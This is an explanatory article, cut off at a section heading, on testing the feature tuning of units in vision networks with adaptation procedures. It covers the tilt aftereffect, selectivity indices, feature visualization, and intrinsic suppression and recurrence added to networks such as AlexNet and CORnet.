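# Testing the feature tuning of units in vision networks with adaptation procedures

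## What tuning and adaptation are, and why a standard network does not adapt

Visual adaptation is a temporary change in a visual system's responses after exposure to a stimulus. Vision scientists study adaptation itself and also use it to infer which features of an image the visual system handles separately. They show an observer one image for a while, then a second, and measure how the first changes the response to the second. Researchers have since applied this procedure to deep neural networks that learn to recognise objects from large sets of photographs. They want to know what the internal units of such a network respond to, and whether those responses change with recent input as those of neurons do. The procedure does not work on a standard network without modification, because the network keeps no trace of the previous image.

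### Units and tuning curves

A vision network takes in an image as a grid of pixel values and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, each of which outputs a single number, its activation, for a given input. To compute its activation, a unit multiplies the outputs of units in the layer below by a set of weights, adds up the results and, in most networks, replaces a negative total with zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed.

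AlexNet is a typical case, and Vinken, Boix and Kreiman (2020) used it for the experiments in *Incorporating intrinsic suppression in deep neural networks captures dynamics of adaptation*. AlexNet has five convolutional layers, in which each unit receives input from a small patch of the previous layer, followed by three fully connected layers, in which each unit receives input from the whole previous layer. The last layer gives a score for every object category. The fifth convolutional layer alone contains 43,264 units, and no engineer decided what any of them should respond to.

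A tuning curve plots the response of a unit or neuron against one property of the stimulus, such as orientation. Many neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex, fire most for a line at one angle and less as the line turns away from it. Each neuron's curve peaks at its preferred orientation, and the narrower the curve, the more selective the neuron. A neuron with a flat curve is not tuned to orientation, though it may well be tuned to something else.

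One neuron's response is not enough to identify the stimulus. As Dickinson and Badcock (2013) explain in *On the hierarchical inheritance of aftereffects in the visual system*, a high-contrast edge far from the neuron's preferred orientation can produce the same response as a low-contrast edge close to it. Tuning curves are also broad, so a single line excites neurons with a range of preferred orientations, yet people judge orientation more finely than any one curve would allow. A common proposal is that perceived orientation depends on the pattern of responses across the whole population. This proposal explains why adaptation can change what a person sees.

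### The tilt aftereffect

Gibson and Radner described the tilt aftereffect in 1937, and a printed page is enough to reproduce it. *Investigating orientation adaptation following naturalistic film viewing* (A-Izzeddin, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) includes a demonstration. The reader stares for 30 seconds at a dot in the middle of a tilted striped patch and then looks at a vertical one, which appears to lean in the opposite direction.

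The tilted patch is the adapter, the image that comes first and changes the state of the system. The vertical patch is the test stimulus, the image that follows, and the experimenter measures the response to it. The apparent lean is the aftereffect, a change the adapter causes in how an observer perceives or classifies the test stimulus. Palumbo, D'Ascenzo and Tommasi (2017) point out in *High-Level Adaptation and Aftereffects* that identifying a change requires a comparison. An adapt-then-test procedure therefore measures responses to the same test stimuli with and without a preceding adapter.

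The direction of the tilt aftereffect depends on the angle between the adapter and the test pattern. When they differ by less than about 50 degrees, the test appears to turn away from the adapter, usually by no more than about 3 degrees. At larger angles, it appears to turn slightly toward the adapter. According to the studies that A-Izzeddin and colleagues review, the effect also grows with the logarithm of the adaptation time and levels off after roughly an hour.

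The repulsion arises because only some neurons lose sensitivity. In an invented example, three groups of neurons prefer −20, 0 and +20 degrees from vertical, and they respond to a vertical line with strengths 5, 10 and 5. If perceived orientation is the average of the preferred orientations, weighted by response, the line looks vertical. A long look at a pattern tilted to +20 degrees then reduces only the third group's response to the line, from 5 to 3. The weighted average becomes (−20 × 5 + 0 × 10 + 20 × 3) / 18, or about −2.2 degrees, so the same vertical line now looks tilted away from the adapter.

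Dickinson and Badcock describe a fuller version of this calculation. It doubles every angle, because a line turned through 180 degrees is the same line, and then adds the responses as vectors. The three-group version produces only repulsion, and explaining the weak attraction at wide angles requires further assumptions.

### The psychologist's microelectrode

An aftereffect can be evidence of tuning. Suppose that looking at property A for a while changes the perception of A but not of B. If one mechanism responded to both alike, exposure to A should also have changed its response to B. So some mechanism responds to A and responds less, or not at all, to B. Webster (2015), in *Visual Adaptation*, summarizes this as "if it adapts, it's there" and treats selectivity as the hallmark of adaptation, meaning that sensitivity falls for stimuli similar to the adapting stimulus but not for sufficiently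 different ones.

The classic example of this inference is an experiment by Blakemore and Campbell, which Dickinson and Badcock recount. The researchers measured how much contrast an observer needs to detect a grating, a pattern of parallel stripes. After the observer had adapted to a grating of one orientation, the plot of sensitivity against orientation showed a notch centred on the adapter's orientation. There was no such notch for gratings whose stripe spacing differed substantially from the adapter's. The conclusion was that the visual system has mechanisms tuned jointly to orientation and stripe spacing. The notch also appears when observers move their eyes freely over the adapter, which exposes every point on the retina to light and dark stripes in turn. That rules out fatigue in patches of the retina as the explanation and suggests that the observer loses sensitivity to an orientation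 at a certain scale.

A physiologist can measure tuning directly by recording from a single neuron in an animal's brain with a microelectrode while lines of different orientations appear on a screen. Psychologists usually cannot do this with human volunteers, but they can measure how much sensitivity a person loses after adaptation. Plotted against orientation, this loss looks much like the tuning curve recorded with a microelectrode. This is why aftereffects have been called the psychologist's microelectrode, an aphorism that Dickinson and Badcock trace to Frisby. They add that adaptation became the method of choice for inferring the components of vision where neural recordings are missing.

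Psychologists later applied the method to much more than stripes. *A tilt after-effect for images of buildings* treats any repulsive aftereffect as evidence that neural populations selectively encode a feature, and lists shape, glossiness and facial expression among the attributes for which researchers have drawn that conclusion. It also acknowledges that low-level adaptation might produce some of these effects, which is one of several reasons to doubt the inference.

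Two cautions about evidence from aftereffects also apply to networks. First, an observer may report a tilt because their way of answering has changed, even if their perception has not. *Are high-level aftereffects perceptual?* therefore gives weight to changes in measured sensitivity near the adapted value, which a shift in the observer's decision habits does not easily explain. Second, Webster notes that two patterns that produce the same net activity at the sites that control adaptation leave the system in the same state, even when the observer can tell the patterns apart. A missing aftereffect is therefore weaker evidence than a present one, even in a system that adapts.

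### Why the test image must stay the same

In most experiments on tuning, the experimenter changes the image and records how the response changes. This leaves it unclear whether the response reflects the image itself or what the animal perceives. For example, researchers can record from many neurons in a macaque's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the pathway for object recognition, and train a decoder, a simple linear formula, to predict an object's position in the picture from the responses. These decoders work, but because an object normally appears to be where it is, the neurons may reflect either the position the animal perceives or just where the light fell on the retina.

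In *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks*, Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues (2026) used a moving adapter to separate the two. Twenty-two people watched stripes drift left or right, for 30 seconds at first and then in 3-second top-ups. After each exposure, a stationary object appeared for a tenth of a second, and the participants clicked where its centre had been. On average, they placed it 0.20 degrees of visual angle too far left after rightward motion and 0.13 degrees too far right after leftward motion. Their judgements of its vertical position did not shift.

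The object image was identical in every condition, so the difference in results must come from the state in which the adapter left the observer. Using two opposite adapters adds a safeguard, because a general drift in people's clicks would have pushed both results the same way.

A response to an unchanged test stimulus is perception-like if, after adaptation, it shifts in the same direction as human reports. (Yakubovskaya and colleagues write "perceptually aligned".) The term describes only the direction of the shift, implies nothing about experience, and applies to neurons as well as people. The same team trained decoders on the responses of macaque neurons before adaptation and applied them, without retraining, to responses after it. The decoded position moved 0.71 degrees to the left after rightward motion, but the shift of 0.14 degrees to the right after leftward motion was not statistically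 distinguishable from zero, so the evidence from the monkeys is solid for only one direction of motion.

### Why a static network must give a null result

A static network is one whose output depends only on the current input. AlexNet is an example: Vinken and colleagues describe its activations as "a fixed function of the input image". Write *x* for the pixels of an image, *r* for the activation of some unit, and *f* for the whole chain of weighted sums that leads from one to the other. Then:

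*r* = *f*(*x*)

*r*(test after adapter) − *r*(test alone) = *f*(*x*_test) − *f*(*x*_test) = 0

The adapter does not appear on the right-hand side of the second line because *f* does not take it as an input. The difference is therefore exactly zero for every unit, every adapter and every length of exposure, as it is for anything computed from the activations, such as a tuning curve, a decoded position or the category the network assigns. The only practical condition is that the network runs in its testing mode. Some networks have steps that add randomness or keep running averages over recent images during training, and an experimenter who leaves those steps switched on could mistake their effects for adaptation.

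This zero is not evidence for or against tuning, because the adapt-then-test procedure returns zero whether or not a unit is tuned. For example, it returns zero both for a unit with a sharp peak at vertical and for a unit that outputs the same number for every image.

The same is true of real networks. Yakubovskaya and colleagues trained decoders on the features of VGG-16, a standard feedforward network for object recognition. The decoded positions correlated with the true ones at 0.84 horizontally and 0.87 vertically, compared with about 0.60 and 0.68 for the macaque neurons. By that measure, the network encodes position better than the recorded neurons do, but no adapter can shift its decoded positions because earlier inputs don't affect its current responses.

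### Ways to give a network a past

In 2017 the review *Adaptation in the visual cortex* noted that nobody had yet used deep networks to model adaptation in cortex. It suggested two extensions that might make this possible. One was recurrent connections, which feed a network's activity back into it over time. The other was divisive normalization extended over time, in which past activity scales down the present response. Researchers have since produced adaptation effects in networks in three ways.

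- **Add an adaptation state to a trained network.** The experimenter gives every unit a stored value that tracks its recent activity and changes its next response. Vinken and colleagues did this in AlexNet, with a value that builds up while a unit is active and decays when input stops. They used the same two settings for every unit and did not fit them to neural or behavioural data. A later network in *Noisy models of the ventral stream reveal the impact of recurrence* builds on their rule and adds noise.
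- **Train a network that has memory.** Here the experimenter supplies recurrent connections or adjustable adaptation settings, and a task in which earlier input affects performance. Training then determines how the past influences the response.
- **Use a network that takes several frames.** Networks for recognising actions in video receive a sequence of images as one input, so the adapter and the test stimulus can sit in the same clip. Yakubovskaya and colleagues gave one such network, SlowFast, movies of drifting gratings followed by a still object.

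In the first two cases the response becomes *r* = *f*(*x*, *s*), where *s* is a state left by earlier images. In the third it becomes a function of several frames, *r* = *f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ). The second line of the proof then no longer holds, provided that the adapter can affect *s* or is among the frames. If the experimenter resets a recurrent network's memory between images, or if the adapter falls outside the stretch of video that the network takes in at once, the response to the test image again does not depend on the adapter.

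This makes an aftereffect possible but does not guarantee one. A null result from such a network is therefore a finding about how it uses recent input.

### Adaptation is not fine-tuning

Machine-learning researchers use the word "adaptation" differently, for lasting changes meant to improve a network's performance on new data. In fine-tuning, an engineer continues training a trained network on new examples. In domain adaptation, an engineer adjusts a network that learned from one kind of image, such as daylight photographs, so that it works on another kind, such as night scenes.

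Webster operationally defines visual adaptation as a brief and temporary change in sensitivity or perception, together with the aftereffects that remain after the stimulus is gone. Webster notes that adaptation can be hard to separate from learning in living visual systems. The two are easier to separate in a network, because the experimenter can check whether the weights have changed.

Whether an adjustment counts as adaptation in the sense used by vision scientists depends on how long it lasts and what it is for, rather than on which part of the network it changes. *Adaptive whitening in neural populations with gain-modulating interneurons* (2023) presents a model in which a population of neurons adapts only by changing gains, the factors that multiply each response, while the strengths of the connections stay fixed. These changes are rapid and reversible, so they count as adaptation in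 this sense. The paper also mentions that engineers have adjusted gains to help trained networks cope with images unlike their training data. If an experimenter fine-tuned AlexNet on a thousand tilted gratings, its response to a vertical grating might well change, but the change would last until someone trained the network again.

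## Measuring a unit's tuning by reading its activations

An experimenter can find out what a unit in a network responds to without using an adapter, because every activation can be read directly. They present a series of images and record the unit's output for each. The resulting tuning curve is also the baseline for an adaptation test.

### From a set of images to a tuning curve

The experimenter starts with images that vary in one property and as little as possible in anything else. For their face experiments, Vinken and colleagues made 101 images that run from an average male face to an average female one, then recorded AlexNet's activations for each. A static network needs to see each image only once, but a neuron's response varies from trial to trial, so a physiologist has to average over repeats.

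Next, the experimenter excludes units that barely respond to any image in the set. Vinken and colleagues kept 556 of the 4,096 units in fc7, AlexNet's second fully connected layer, so their results cover about 14% of the layer. The excluded units may respond strongly to images that are not faces.

Plotting a remaining unit's activation against the position of the face in the series gives its tuning curve. Gratings take more work because they also differ in the spacing of their stripes and in phase, the position of the stripes within the image. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026), a study of networks that predict neural activity in the mouse visual cortex, averages each unit's response over all spacings and phases. Another option is to use only the spacing at which the unit is most selective. Averaging flattens the curve of a unit that is selective at one spacing but responds equally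 to every orientation at four others.

### The selectivity index

A selectivity index reduces the curve to one number. Vinken and colleagues took a unit's average activation for the female half of the series, *A*_F, and for the male half, *A*_M, and calculated:

selectivity index = (*A*_F − *A*_M) / (*A*_F + *A*_M)

Four invented units show how it behaves.

| Unit | *A*_F | *A*_M | Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
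| A | 9 | 3 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| C | 1 | 9 | −0.8 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Vinken and colleagues counted a unit as highly selective if its index was above 0.6 or below −0.6. Such a unit responds, on average, more than four times as strongly to one half of the series as to the other.

The index ignores overall strength, so A and B get the same score. This helps in comparing units, but the experimenter has to remove weak ones first, because a unit that averages 0.001 for female faces and zero for male faces would score a perfect 1. The index also doesn't show the shape of the curve. Unit D would get the same score whether it responded equally to every face or only to faces near the middle of the series.

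Negative activations can also push the index outside its intended range. For example, averages of 3 and −1 give an index of 2. AlexNet avoids this by replacing negative totals with zero, but other models need a correction. *A Bayes-Markov Neuromorphic Model of Cortical Orientation Selectivity* (2026) uses the same formula to compare a unit's responses at its preferred orientation and at right angles to it. It first rescales all responses from between −1 and 1 to between 0 and 1, which changes the index. Responses of 0.8 and 0.2 have an index of 0.6, but rescaling turns them into 0.9 and 0.6, which have an index of 0.2. Comparing index values between studies therefore requires checking how each handled negative responses.

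### Orientation tuning in vision transformers

In *IRIS*, Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) applied the direct method to vision transformers. These networks cut an image into patches and can combine information from all of them in every layer, whereas a unit in AlexNet's first layers receives input from only a small area. They wanted to know whether orientation tuning like that of the primary visual cortex emerges without this restriction. They tested trained networks from several families at nine depths, using 720 gratings per network to cover every combination of 36 orientations, five stripe spacings and four phases.

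Units are harder to identify in a transformer because much of the activity passes through a shared stream of numbers, and an engineer could rotate that stream's coordinates without changing what the network computes. For their main analysis of single units, Mohan and colleagues therefore trained a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network, on each layer. It re-expresses the layer's activity as a combination of many features, few of which are active at once. They treated each feature as a unit because it outputs a single number.

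Their index uses the whole tuning curve. Each orientation is represented by an arrow that points at twice the orientation's angle and is as long as the unit's response. The index is the length of the arrows' vector sum divided by the sum of their individual lengths. It is 1 if the unit responds to a single orientation and 0 if it responds equally to all of them. To avoid negative lengths, the researchers first subtracted the lowest response on the curve from every response. As a result, a curve that varies only between 10.0 and 10.1 scores the same as one of the same shape that varies between 0 and 0.1.

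A unit can also score well by chance. Mohan and colleagues shuffled the orientation labels repeatedly and counted a unit as selective only if fewer than 5% of the shuffled versions matched its score. Even a shallow tuning curve can pass this test if it is orderly, so passing does not show that orientation affects the unit much. Chance is also a concern with units that seem tuned to the number of objects in an image, where the size of the image sample matters.

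Selective units were most common in the early layers of most networks. Their tuning was about as sharp as that of neurons in the primary visual cortex, with the response falling to half its peak within 15 to 40 degrees of the preferred orientation. The researchers also measured whether gratings of similar orientation produced similar activity across a whole layer. In most families this measure rose in the early layers and then fell, but the depth of the fall varied:

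- In DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from images without labels, it stayed high until about 60% of the way through the network.
- In AIMv2, which learns by predicting successive parts of its input, it had collapsed by about 10% of the way through.
- In MAE, which learns to fill in missing patches, it was still rising at the last layer.

Size made little difference except in AIMv2, whose larger versions have wider layers but not more layers. Mohan and colleagues conclude that the training method matters most. That is plausible, but they tested only about one family of networks per method, so it is hard to separate the method's effect from the effects of everything else a family shares.

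One network can have more selective units than another even though those units are less selective. DINOv3 had more orientation-selective units than DINOv2, but they were more broadly tuned. *Category-Selective Neurons in Deep Networks* (2025) similarly reports that a higher proportion of units were selective for object categories in CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, than in the purely visual network ResNet, but CLIP's units were less selective.

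### Blur-selective units and the choice of stimuli

An older study of AlexNet shows how much the measured tuning depends on the images. Physiologists had found that some neurons in V4, an intermediate area of the macaque visual cortex, responded more to blurred shapes than to sharp ones. In *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity*, Entezari and Bair (2019) showed the network 2,534 similar images, made up of 362 versions of simple shapes at seven levels of blur.

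They used two criteria, both of which required a unit's strongest response to be at an intermediate level of blur. Under the lax criterion, the unit's average response at that level also had to exceed its averages for the sharpest and the blurriest shapes. Under the strict one, that average had to exceed every single response at those two extremes. Of the 256 distinct units in the second convolutional layer, 28 met the lax criterion and seven (about 3%) met the strict one. In the next two layers, 11% and 9% of units met the strict criterion.

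Entezari and Bair then searched 50,000 photographs for the patches that excited or suppressed each unit most. Some of the seven units did respond most strongly to regions that were out of focus. Another responded to a boundary with blur on one side and sharp texture on the other. The researchers inspected all 256 units by eye and judged that 36 responded mainly to such boundaries. The shape test had missed most of these because blurring a whole shape raises the response from one side of the boundary and lowers it from the other.

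The shapes were also weak stimuli. In the second layer's units for black-and-white patterns, the strongest responses to shapes averaged about a third of the strongest responses to photographs. In the last two layers the figure was below 10%. A tuning curve measured with such images covers only the bottom of a unit's range. Researchers can check for this in advance. For example, *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) compares the activations produced by gratings and moving patterns with those produced by 100 seconds of natural video, and finds them similar in the network it studies.

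### Making an image that drives a unit

Feature visualization removes the need to choose a stimulus set. Starting from random noise, a program calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter a unit's activation, makes the changes that increase it, and repeats. The resulting image is often unrecognizable. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) includes an image that a version of AlexNet classifies as a bell pepper, though a person cannot see one in it. Researchers usually add constraints that favour natural-looking images, but *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that these can introduce their own biases.

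Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, applied feature visualization to a network that predicts functional MRI measurements of human brain activity from a video network's features. They made still images for seven brain regions, including the fusiform face area, which responds more to faces than to other objects. Their target was the average prediction for a region minus the average for the rest of the cortex, so the results describe groups of outputs rather than single units. They avoided image generators trained on photographs because a generator that has learned to draw faces could be the source of a face in the image.

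All five attempts for the face region produced images with features such as eyes, noses and mouths. The network predicted an activity of 0.339 for the best image, about four times the 0.080 it predicted for a photograph of a face, and −0.020 for random noise. The comparison used only one photograph. Bladon and Bent did not show the images to people in a scanner, so the result is only about the network's predictions.

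Such an image shows that a certain combination of features is enough to produce a strong response. In this case it also links a set of outputs to faces, even though nobody chose faces as stimuli. It does not show that the response is specific, since the image made for V3, an early visual area, produced a higher prediction for V4 (0.251) than for V3 (0.179). The strongest image is also not always the most informative, since the clearest face that Bladon and Bent obtained did not have the highest activation.

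An optimized image also gives only one point on a tuning curve. Suppose two units both reach their maximum activation of 10 for a vertical line, but for a line tilted 20 degrees from vertical, one gives 9 and the other gives 1. The procedure could produce the same image for both, although the second unit is far more selective. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) proved more generally that, without strong assumptions about a unit, its maximum and minimum do not determine its response to other images. They also compared the activity produced by optimized images and by photographs of the same category in Inception-V1, an object-recognition network. Through the first two-thirds of the layers, the activity differed about as much as it did between photographs of unrelated categories. They recommend optimized images for exploration but not for confirming a hypothesis.

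Predicting responses to new images is a better test of a proposed tuning. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) used network models of several hundred macaque neurons to search 1.2 million photographs for those that most and least excited each modeled neuron. A language model described what each neuron's images had in common, and an image generator made new pictures from the description. For 96.1% of the V4 neurons, the new pictures drove the predicted response above the 95th percentile for natural images. Random photographs did so for about 10%. This test also used the models' predictions rather than recordings from the neurons, but it shows that a description can apply to images other than those it was based on.

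### What a tuning curve leaves open

A good set of photographs can still leave a unit's tuning ambiguous, because properties such as colour and texture often occur together. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) tried to separate such properties by raising or lowering one feature inside a network and reconstructing an image from the altered activity. They then asked a language model to predict which of two new photographs would activate the feature more. For bird photographs and the network DINOv3, it was right 66.3% of the time after seeing the feature's most activating images and 68.2% when it also saw the reconstructions. Replacing the reconstructions with the least activating images, which showed a wider range of the feature's ordinary responses, raised accuracy to 73.0%. With a more general set of photographs, the reconstructions sometimes reduced accuracy.

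A tuning curve also does not show how a unit's inputs produce its tuning. The same curve, with the strongest response to vertical lines, can arise because vertical lines excite the unit or because all other lines suppress it. Entezari and Bair did not determine which connections create blur selectivity. A researcher can investigate this by tracing the network's weights, which is a separate analysis from measuring the curve.

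A unit's tuning also doesn't show that later layers use its signal. Mohan and colleagues trained a linear decoder to recover a grating's orientation, and it accounted for more than 95% of the variation at every depth they tested, including layers where orientation no longer organized the activity. But a decoder can recover information that the network doesn't use. To test whether the network uses a unit's signal, an experimenter has to change the unit's activation and see whether the output changes.

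### What an adaptation test could add

Psychologists use adaptation because they lack direct recordings, but researchers can read a network's activations directly. Reading activations is quicker and does not depend on an assumption about how units adapt, so an adaptation test has to offer some other advantage.

Adaptation might reveal which inputs drive a unit's response to each image, which its tuning curve doesn't show. Vinken and colleagues note that in the macaque's inferior temporal cortex, two adapters can excite a neuron equally, yet the neuron's response to an image falls more when the adapter was that same image. Adaptation in the neuron's inputs can explain this difference, but the neuron's own past activity cannot. Suppose a unit responds with 10 to image A through one group of inputs and with 10 to image B through another, so its tuning curve has the same height for both. If exposure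 to A weakens only the first group, the unit's next response might be 6 to A and still 10 to B, ignoring any adaptation in the unit itself. In a network, however, the experimenter could also find the two groups by reading the activations in the layer below.

The stronger reason is that researchers can compare people, animals and networks by running the same adapt-then-test procedure on all three. They can read the activation of every unit only in the network, so there they can infer a unit's tuning from adaptation alone and check the answer against its measured tuning curve.

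## Adding adaptation to a trained network

Vinken and colleagues gave each unit in a trained AlexNet an adaptation state, a single number that lowers the unit's next response. They call the mechanism intrinsic suppression because a unit's own past activity, rather than a signal from its neighbours, reduces its response. The weights stay fixed, so each unit keeps its original tuning until the first adapter appears.

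### The intrinsic suppression rule

Time runs in steps. At each step *t*, two lines of arithmetic update every unit:

*s*ₜ = α*s*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)*r*ₜ₋₁

*r*ₜ = σ(*b* + *Wx*ₜ − β*s*ₜ)

The first line updates the adaptation state, *s*, which is a running average of the unit's past responses, *r*. Vinken and colleagues set α to 0.96, so each new state is 96% of the old state plus 4% of the previous response. The state would never change if α were 1, and would equal the previous response if α were 0.

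The second line computes the response. The term *b* + *Wx*ₜ, called the drive here, is the weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus its bias, a constant learned in training. The unit calculates it the same way with or without adaptation. The rule subtracts β times the state from the drive, and σ then replaces a negative result with zero. Vinken and colleagues set β to 0.7. A β of zero gives back the static network, and a negative β would make past activity strengthen the response. The subtraction acts like temporarily lowering the unit's bias and changes nothing else about the unit.

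Suppose a unit with zero bias receives a drive of 1 for 100 steps, no drive for 10 steps, and then a drive of 1 again.

| Step | Drive | State | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 101 | 0 | 0.59 | 0 |
| 110 | 0 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 111 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.73 |

The response stops falling when the state equals it, so *r* = 1 − 0.7*r*, which gives *r* = 1/1.7, or about 0.59. The state loses 4% of its value at each blank step, so 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%, of the suppression remains at the test, after 10 blank steps. Suppression builds up faster than it fades because a suppressed unit feeds less activity into its own state. It reaches half its final level in about 10 steps but takes about 17 blank steps to lose half its strength.

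Vinken and colleagues used this pattern of 100 adapter steps and 10 blank steps in their face experiments. Their blank was a uniform grey image, and some units respond to grey, so a real unit's state might not decay toward zero as it does here.

### Dividing instead of subtracting

The state does not record which image built it up, so the rule subtracts the same amount whatever image comes next. A weak response therefore loses a larger share than a strong one. Suppose the unit in the example gets a drive of 1 from a vertical grating and 0.5 from a tilted one. Immediately after a long exposure to the vertical grating, the rule subtracts 0.41 from both, which leaves responses of 0.59 and 0.09.

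Brands, Oz and Groen (2024), in *Divisive normalization captures perceptual and neural interaction effects*, used temporal divisive normalization instead, in which past activity reduces the factor that multiplies the drive:

*G*ₜ = α*G*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)*r*ₜ₋₁

*r*ₜ = σ(*L*ₜ) × √(*K* − *G*ₜ₋₁) / *c*

*L* is the drive and *G* is a running average like *s*. *K* limits how strongly the unit can respond, and *c* controls how strong the drive must be before the response levels off. (The symbols follow the earlier equations. Brands and colleagues write σ for *c* and use α to weight the new response rather than the old average.) Feeding the response back in this way produces divisive suppression, even though the formula doesn't divide by past activity.

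With *K* and *c* both set to 1, the response to a constant drive of 1 falls from 1 to 0.62, close to the result of the subtractive rule. But the response to the tilted grating falls from 0.5 to 0.31, so both responses fall by 38%.

This difference affects measurements of tuning. Before adaptation, a selectivity index comparing the two gratings is (1 − 0.5) / (1 + 0.5), or 0.33. Divisive suppression leaves the index at 0.33, but subtractive suppression raises it to 0.74, above the cut-off of 0.6 that Vinken and colleagues used for highly selective units. If adaptation sharpens a unit's tuning in an experiment, the sharpening may therefore result only from the experimenter's choice of subtractive suppression.

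Brands and colleagues also made *K* in the first layer depend on the contrast of the object in the image. Their divisive network therefore had a contrast adjustment as well as a memory, which complicates any comparison with the subtractive rule.

### More than one time scale

An exponential process such as the decay of *s* loses the same share of its value at every step. Adaptation in real neurons is often closer to a power law, which falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. A sum of exponentials that decay at different speeds can approximate a power law.

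Sörensen, Bohté and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanisms of human dynamic object recognition revealed by sequential deep neural networks*, compared the two kinds of decay in BLnext, a recurrent network that recognizes objects in a stream of images. For the single exponential they kept α at 0.96 and β at 0.7. They describe these values as fitted to single neurons, but Vinken and colleagues had chosen them only so that suppression would build up and recover gradually. For the power law, Sörensen and colleagues combined two exponentials:

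*s*⁽¹⁾ₜ = 0.96*s*⁽¹⁾ₜ₋₁ + 0.04*r*ₜ₋₁

*s*⁽²⁾ₜ = 0.75*s*⁽²⁾ₜ₋₁ + 0.25*r*ₜ₋₁

*r*ₜ = σ(*b* + *Wx*ₜ − 0.15(*s*⁽¹⁾ₜ + *s*⁽²⁾ₜ))

In the formula printed in the paper, both exponentials share one state. That state would grow by about 70% at every step even in a silent unit, so the version here assumes that each exponential has its own state.

In the single-unit example, the response now settles at 1/1.3, or 0.77, instead of 0.59, and after 10 blank steps it recovers to 0.92 instead of 0.73. The combined rule suppresses slightly more than the single exponential for the first six steps and less from the seventh step on. Sörensen and colleagues wanted this pattern, with the two rules matching over short exposures and the power law suppressing less over long ones. Two exponentials approximate a power law only over the range they cover, which here is from a few steps to a few dozen.

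### Lateral recurrence

In lateral recurrence, a layer's activity at one step feeds the same layer at the next:

*r*ₜ = σ(*b* + *Wx*ₜ + *Ur*ₜ₋₁)

Here *r* is the responses of the whole layer, and *U* is a second set of weights that connect units within the layer. The network stores only the layer's previous activity, so any longer memory has to come from activity that keeps circulating.

Intrinsic suppression with α at zero is a special case of lateral recurrence, in which each unit connects only to itself with a weight of −β. In general, a weight in *U* can be positive or negative and can link units with different tuning. The network has to learn these weights in training, so an experimenter cannot add lateral recurrence to a finished network by choosing two numbers, as they can with α and β for intrinsic suppression.

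The intrinsic version has far fewer parameters than the recurrent one. Vinken and colleagues built a small network with three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer before the final layer. Each convolutional layer had 32 units at each image position, and in the recurrent version each unit received the previous activity of all 32, which takes 32 × 32 weights per layer. The fully connected layer had 1,024 units, each linked to all the others and to itself. Vinken and colleagues count 1,051,648 recurrent weights in all, compared with eight parameters for the intrinsic version, one α and one β for each of the four layers.

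| Mechanism | What it stores | Whose past activity counts | Parameters added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intrinsic suppression | One running average per unit | The unit's own | 2 if all layers share them |
| Power law from two exponentials | Two running averages per unit | The unit's own | 3 if all layers share them |
| Temporal divisive normalization | One running average per unit | The unit's own | 3 per layer (α, *K* and *c*) |
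| Lateral recurrence | The layer's previous activity | Units at the same position, or the whole layer | 1,051,648 in the small network |

Brands and colleagues also tried a multiplicative form of lateral recurrence, in which the signal from the previous step scales the drive instead of adding to it. *Temporal adaptation aids object recognition in deep convolutional neural networks* compares intrinsic and recurrent mechanisms, each in additive and multiplicative form, and finds that the most effective of the four depends on the task and the images. The experimenter therefore has to justify the choice of mechanism.

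### How strong to make the suppression

Setting β above zero makes an active unit respond less later on. The pattern of effects across images and layers can be a finding, because nobody sets it directly, but the fact that a unit adapts, and by how much, is not, because it follows from the choice of β.

Vinken and colleagues used the same α and β in all but one of their simulated experiments, so those effects did not depend on a carefully chosen combination. The exception was a task where people recognized drawings hidden in visual noise. For that task, they lowered β from 0.7 to 0.1 so that AlexNet's improvement after adaptation would match people's. The same change raises the final response in the single-unit example from 0.59 to 0.91. The direction of the effects may well be robust, but a match in size can come from how the parameters are set.

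*Noisy models of the ventral stream reveal the impact of recurrence* (2026) uses a β of 0.06, less than a tenth of the value in AlexNet. The network is CORnet, which has four recurrent stages named after areas of the primate visual system: V1, V2, V4 and IT, the inferior temporal cortex. The two values of β are not directly comparable, because they appear in different equations. The rule in CORnet is:

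*h*ₜ = *W*(*x*ₜ − β*s*ₜ) + (1 − γ)*h*ₜ₋₁ + noise

*r*ₜ = σ(*h*ₜ)

In AlexNet, the experimenter subtracts the state after the weights are applied. Here the subtraction comes before the weights *W*, which combine signals from several units, so the suppression is no longer strictly intrinsic to each unit. A unit's past activity also affects its neighbours, and increases their response where the weight is negative.

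The term (1 − γ)*h*ₜ₋₁ carries part of the previous value forward and increases the effect of a small β. In a simplified version with a single weight of 1, no noise and a constant input of 1, *h* settles at 1/γ without adaptation and at 1/(γ + β) with it. A β of 0.06 therefore reduces the final response by 17% in the IT stage, where γ is 0.3, and by 9% in the V1 stage, where γ is 0.6. In AlexNet's equation, the same β would reduce it by about 6%.

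CORnet also could not simply have used the larger value. The work aimed to reproduce how activity in rat visual cortex changes more slowly in each successive area. This ordering held for β between 0.02 and 0.06, and α had little effect. With β at 0.08 and α at 0.96, activity in the IT stage began to persist abnormally, and restoring the ordering required different values of γ.

An experimenter should also check that the altered network still performs its task. A linear decoder applied to CORnet's last stage identified the object correctly in 55.4% of photographs for the original network and 37.4% for the version with adaptation, noise and carried-over activity. Accuracy was 37.3% with noise and carried-over activity alone, so adaptation did not cause the drop. But the network had been trained without any of these additions, and a drop this large means that the altered version is no longer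 a close substitute for the original.

### Which layers adapt

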